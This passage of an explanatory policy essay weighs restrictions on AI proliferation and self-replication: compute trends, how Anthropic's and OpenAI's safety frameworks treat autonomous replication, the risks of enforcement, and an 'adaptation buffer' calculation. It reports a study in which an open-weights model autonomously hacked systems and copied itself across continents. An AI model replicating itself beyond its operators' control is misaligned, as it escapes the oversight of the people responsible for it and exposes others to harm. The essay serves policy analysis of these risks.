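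The four-month lag partly reflects decisions to publish, so a ban on publishing the most dangerous models would lengthen it for most people. The ban would do less to reduce the number of advanced developers, who would keep the models they had built.

Early restriction is no longer possible for basic software replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across three continents and can run on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Its weights are public, so defenders have to assume that anyone may run a replicator of this kind. Restrictions can still slow the spread of more capable models and of physical replication.

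Limits on training become weaker as methods improve. Sixteen H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while 10,000 of them would need three days. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, sixteen chips could match the performance of the five-year run in about a month.

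This is one reason MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips. If the research ban lengthened the halving time to two years, the same sixteen chips would still need 15 months after four years. But enforcing such a ban would be much harder than counting chips, since a few people with a small computer can test some ideas.

Any lasting limit would need both the United States and China to support it. According to Axios, they agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on superintelligence. The dialogue could lead to limits, but the agreement doesn't restrict weights, chips or training. There is precedent for going further. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States has cooperated with both China and the Soviet Union on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of self-interest. It also helped secure dangerous materials in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed.

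### What AI developers now require

Some AI developers have policies on when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Autonomous replication has become less important in these policies even as models have become better at it.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, made replication a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company made it a "checkpoint" instead, which would lead to more testing and faster preparation but not automatically require the safeguards. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and later decided that replication at that level did not need the stronger standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined the checkpoint as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours, and mentioned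 replication only as an example of another capability that might deserve attention.

The 2026 policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns opportunities for sabotage, and the last concerns automated research in fields such as robotics, energy and AI itself. Replication is no longer on the list. Anthropic (2026) describes three later revisions, up to May 2026, and does not mention adding it back. The automated research threshold could still apply to a system able to design self-replicating factories, but for now Anthropic's tests for that threshold cover only AI research.

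OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication as a "research category", meaning a capability that could cause severe harm but does not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* concludes that this capability therefore no longer delays OpenAI's releases.

That may change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for loss of control, which might cover replication. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also from OpenAI, says that the break-in at Hugging Face had made OpenAI's work on containment more urgent. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework.

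The companies' decisions are defensible if a model that can copy itself can't do much harm afterwards. METR gave rogue replication a lower priority for a similar reason. But replication makes a model's other dangerous abilities harder to withdraw, so it may matter more alongside them than alone. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects to defending only against attacks that somebody can describe in detail, and considers this approach especially bad when the risk is autonomous replication.

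Anthropic's policy also explains that one company's restraint may achieve little, because if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic therefore promises to delay highly capable models only in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its main competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Such promises make sense in an assurance game, because visible restraint reassures the other players. However, Anthropic itself would judge whether the conditions applied, and no company's policy can stop someone who builds a model privately and orders it to replicate.

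### The case against restriction

Whoever enforces a restriction gains power over everybody else. Under Herd's moratorium, the first holders would keep the only AGIs and decide who had broken the rules. Other countries might receive medicines and cheap energy, but they could not insist on them once the first holders were too strong to challenge. Restrictions on chips and weights would have a similar but milder effect, since they would protect the companies and countries that already lead.

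Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this concentration would also make society less safe. If a few companies supplied all the advanced models, a flaw in one model could affect every product that relied on it. They doubt that governments could enforce non-proliferation anyway, because many people know how to build advanced models and the cost keeps falling.

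A restriction may also lead to war. A state that accepts a permanent ban on AGI while a rival keeps its AGI will probably grow weaker relative to that rival. In Goldstein's bargaining model, the weakening state therefore has a reason to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. The holders of AGI may also attack if they believe someone is about to break the ban.

Such beliefs can be wrong. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. Under MAIM, states would repeatedly have to decide whether a rival's project was dangerous. If a state made this judgement every month, and each judgement had a 1% chance of leading to a mistaken attack, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be 70%.

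An attack can also push a programme into secrecy. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 led Iraq to begin a larger and more determined secret weapons programme. Sabotaging a visible data centre might lead its owner to hide the next one in a mine.

Finally, restriction can leave society unprepared. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that new capabilities soon become cheap enough for many people to acquire. If governments rely on preventing people from acquiring them, hospitals, power companies and software developers have less reason to prepare. They also miss the chance to learn from smaller disasters caused by weaker systems.

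Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put resilience at the centre of AI policy. They favour measures that would help whether AI develops slowly or quickly, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government and encouragement for defenders to adopt AI. Buterin's programme of defensive technology has a similar aim. None of these measures requires governments to decide in advance who can be trusted with advanced AI.

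### How supporters can reply

Restriction doesn't have to produce a single winner. The nuclear treaty limited the number of armed states without giving any one of them control of the others, and Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar outcome for AI. MIRI's proposed treaty would bind the leading countries too, although a halt would preserve any lead they had when it began. Unlimited spread could also concentrate power, if one of a hundred holders won a war against the rest.

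Avoiding restriction does not remove the danger of war either. In the earlier first-strike game, a holder with ninety-nine rivals had reason to attack at a far lower level of distrust than a holder with eight. Preventing the spread from nine holders to a hundred might be worth some risk of conflict, but bombing a data centre to prevent a tenth would be much harder to justify.

The argument for resilience is strongest for dangers that people can practise against. Software companies can fix the flaws that small attacks expose, and hospitals can learn from a small epidemic how to handle a larger one. But an attack from a hidden factory might come only once, with a weapon that its rivals had never seen. Resilience would still help if it included hidden reserves and spare industrial capacity, but few hospitals or software companies could provide these.

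Narayanan and Kapoor would question this scenario, because they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, and doubt that superintelligence will suddenly make existing defences useless. If they are right, a hidden factory would probably need its owner's help for many years, which would give inspectors time to find it, but if they are wrong, society may not be able to adapt quickly enough. This uncertainty also makes it risky to give any government emergency powers over AI, since it might keep them even if there turned out to be no emergency.

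### Using restriction to buy time

The two approaches can work together if restrictions last long enough for defenders to prepare. Toner calls the period between the first appearance of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Let L be the length of this period and D the time that defenders need. Society is then exposed for

D − L

if D is longer than L. Suppose that defenders need 18 months and a capability spreads after four. They are exposed for 14 months, and if the chance of a catastrophe is 10% per year of exposure, the total risk is about 12%. If controls on weights delayed the spread by another eight months, the exposure would fall to six months and the risk to about 5%.

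However, new capabilities keep arriving. If one appeared every six months and each left a 14-month gap, society would always be exposed to two or three at once. Extending L or shortening D would reduce this number. A developer can do both by giving defenders early access to a new model while keeping its weights secret, much as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

The best mix of restrictions and defences depends on what people can still prevent. For small self-replicating models that anyone can download, governments can only strengthen defences. For more capable models, a delay of several months could give defenders time to repair software or prepare vaccines. Complete self-replicating factories and interstellar probes do not exist yet, so strict limits on them would sacrifice little today and might prevent irreversible mistakes.

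Limits on growth need an additional safeguard because hiding works best when rivals restrain themselves. Members could keep factories in reserve, as described earlier, and agree in advance what evidence would allow them to expand again.

An expiry date could reduce the danger that temporary powers become permanent. Members would have to renew the restrictions every few years, and could let them lapse if defences had improved enough. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely, and in 1995 they chose indefinitely. Members still review the treaty every five years, but the states without nuclear weapons can no longer use renewal as leverage to demand progress on disarmament. A treaty on self-replication could avoid this by allowing only fixed-term extensions and requiring most states without AGI to consent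 to each one.
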